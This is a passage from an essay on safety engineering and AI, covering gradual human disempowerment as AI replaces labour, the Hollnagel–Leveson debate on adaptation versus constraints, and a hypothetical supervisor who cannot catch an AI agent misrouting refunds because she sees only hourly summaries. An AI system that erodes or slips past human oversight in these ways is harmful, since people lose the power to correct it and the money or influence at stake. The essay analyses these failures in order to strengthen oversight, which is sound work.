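Some processes have no controller to put at the top of the diagram. For example, nobody runs a market economy, but it mostly produces things people want to buy. Barrett and colleagues' analysis excludes systems without a single controller.

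*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize power. People influence these systems deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, but also because the systems need human work to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% of US economic output is consumer spending. Businesses therefore depend on people both to make their products and to buy them.

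If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike by 80% of employees stops 80% of a firm's output if employees do all the work equally, but only 8% if AI does 90% of it. Workers still have the right to strike, so the arrow stays in the diagram, but it represents much less power. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits also has less reason to please its citizens. This can happen even if no company or government wants it. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

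Chin and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by defining control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably meet them. People can then lose control even if no AI gains it, because disruption by AI may be enough to keep them from reaching their goals.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, the society they describe slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks the resulting conflict could reverse a trend or cause a sudden break well before the slow decline is complete. His evidence is largely historical analogies, which he says he uses mainly to illustrate recurring patterns.

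Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to use the state to protect their economic power, but think that companies' growing wealth would undermine the attempt. The two papers differ on whether such opposition would come while people still had enough power for it to work.

Political opposition is a correction with a long delay. Automation continues if opposition is weak, but strong opposition that responds to old problems may overshoot. Overshoot would be more consistent with the reversals Jedlička expects than with a smooth decline. California's No Robo Bosses Act is a small correction. Researchers could look for lost power directly by estimating how much output a strike would stop or how much tax revenue comes from wages. These figures might change years before living standards fell, since Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay prosperous at first while losing influence.

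### Constraint or adaptation?

STAMP treats safety as enforcing constraints. Erik Hollnagel, who designed FRAM, puts more weight on people's ability to adapt. He calls the usual approach "Safety-I", which tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, and proposes "Safety-II", which tries to make as many things as possible go right. Working conditions rarely match the plan exactly, so people adjust what they do. According to Hollnagel, these adjustments explain both why work usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

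His ideas are part of a field called resilience engineering. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues write in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities* that the field presents safety in healthcare as a product of everyday variation and the capacity to adapt. Provan (2019) describes the practical aim as decentralising decisions and learning to "guide adaptability".

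The criticism matters for control structures because design documents leave out most of these adjustments. Suppose a clerk at an insurer phones customers whenever a claim looks odd, although no procedure requires it. If the insurer replaces the clerk with an AI that checks every field on the form, the diagram keeps the same boxes and arrows, but the phone calls stop without anyone having decided to stop them.

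Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, answers that Safety-I is a straw man, because in 40 years of safety engineering she had not come across an industry that worked the way Hollnagel describes. She calls her own approach, which includes STAMP, Safety-III. In the 2026 paper she also objects that "going right" is too vague to be a safety goal, because a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the surrounding area.

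She adds that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a massive overdose. In a hospital case, a nurse had never given patients a certain drug before one type of operation, and no harm had followed. Then the hospital introduced a new procedure that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. Studying the earlier operations would have suggested that leaving out the drug was safe.

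Leveson does not want to prevent people from adapting. She defines resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unexpected happens. People can contribute to this only if designers give them information, time and a means of intervening. For example, even adaptable hospital staff need a backup generator in a power cut.

The two sides are therefore closer than their labels suggest. They also share a source in Rasmussen, to whom *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) partly traces resilience engineering. According to *Safe by design?* (2020), they still disagree about human adaptation. Leveson thinks designers have not done their job if safety depends on it, whereas resilience engineers think this dependence is inevitable in a complex system.

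Leveson has the better argument about hazards designers can foresee, because it makes little sense to rely on a nurse's alertness when changing the handover procedure would solve the problem. But she accepts that designers can't provide for everything, so some adaptation will always be necessary. The insurer could draw on both approaches by watching the clerk work before automating the job. It could then add the phone calls to the procedure and keep someone with the time and authority to investigate oddities the procedure doesn't cover.

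### A controller who only takes the blame

An organisation may have a reason to keep a person in the diagram even if that person controls very little. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the technology and its designers as a car's crumple zone protects passengers in a crash. Leveson likewise writes that operators have been a convenient scapegoat after accidents, drawing attention away from mistakes in design and management.

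Suppose an employee supervises 40 customer-service agents overnight. She has a stop button for each agent but sees only an hourly summary of their work. At 2:05 one agent starts sending refunds to the wrong accounts, and by the time the 3:00 summary arrives, the money has gone. The records show that she was on duty and had the authority to stop the agent but didn't. An investigator who looks only at the downward arrow, which represents her control over the agents, will conclude that she was negligent. But she had no way of knowing about the refunds in time, because the feedback represented by the upward arrow came only once an hour.

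The night supervisor did not have the evidence she needed to step in, so training her to be more sceptical would not have saved the money. This differs from automation bias, where a reviewer who trusts a wrong answer may have had the evidence to reject it. A company can look for jobs like hers before anything goes wrong by listing what each controller is responsible for, what they can see and how quickly they can act. If a supervisor must prevent losses that occur between two summaries, the company can send alerts sooner or delay the refunds. If it does neither, whoever decided that hourly summaries were enough is responsible for those losses.
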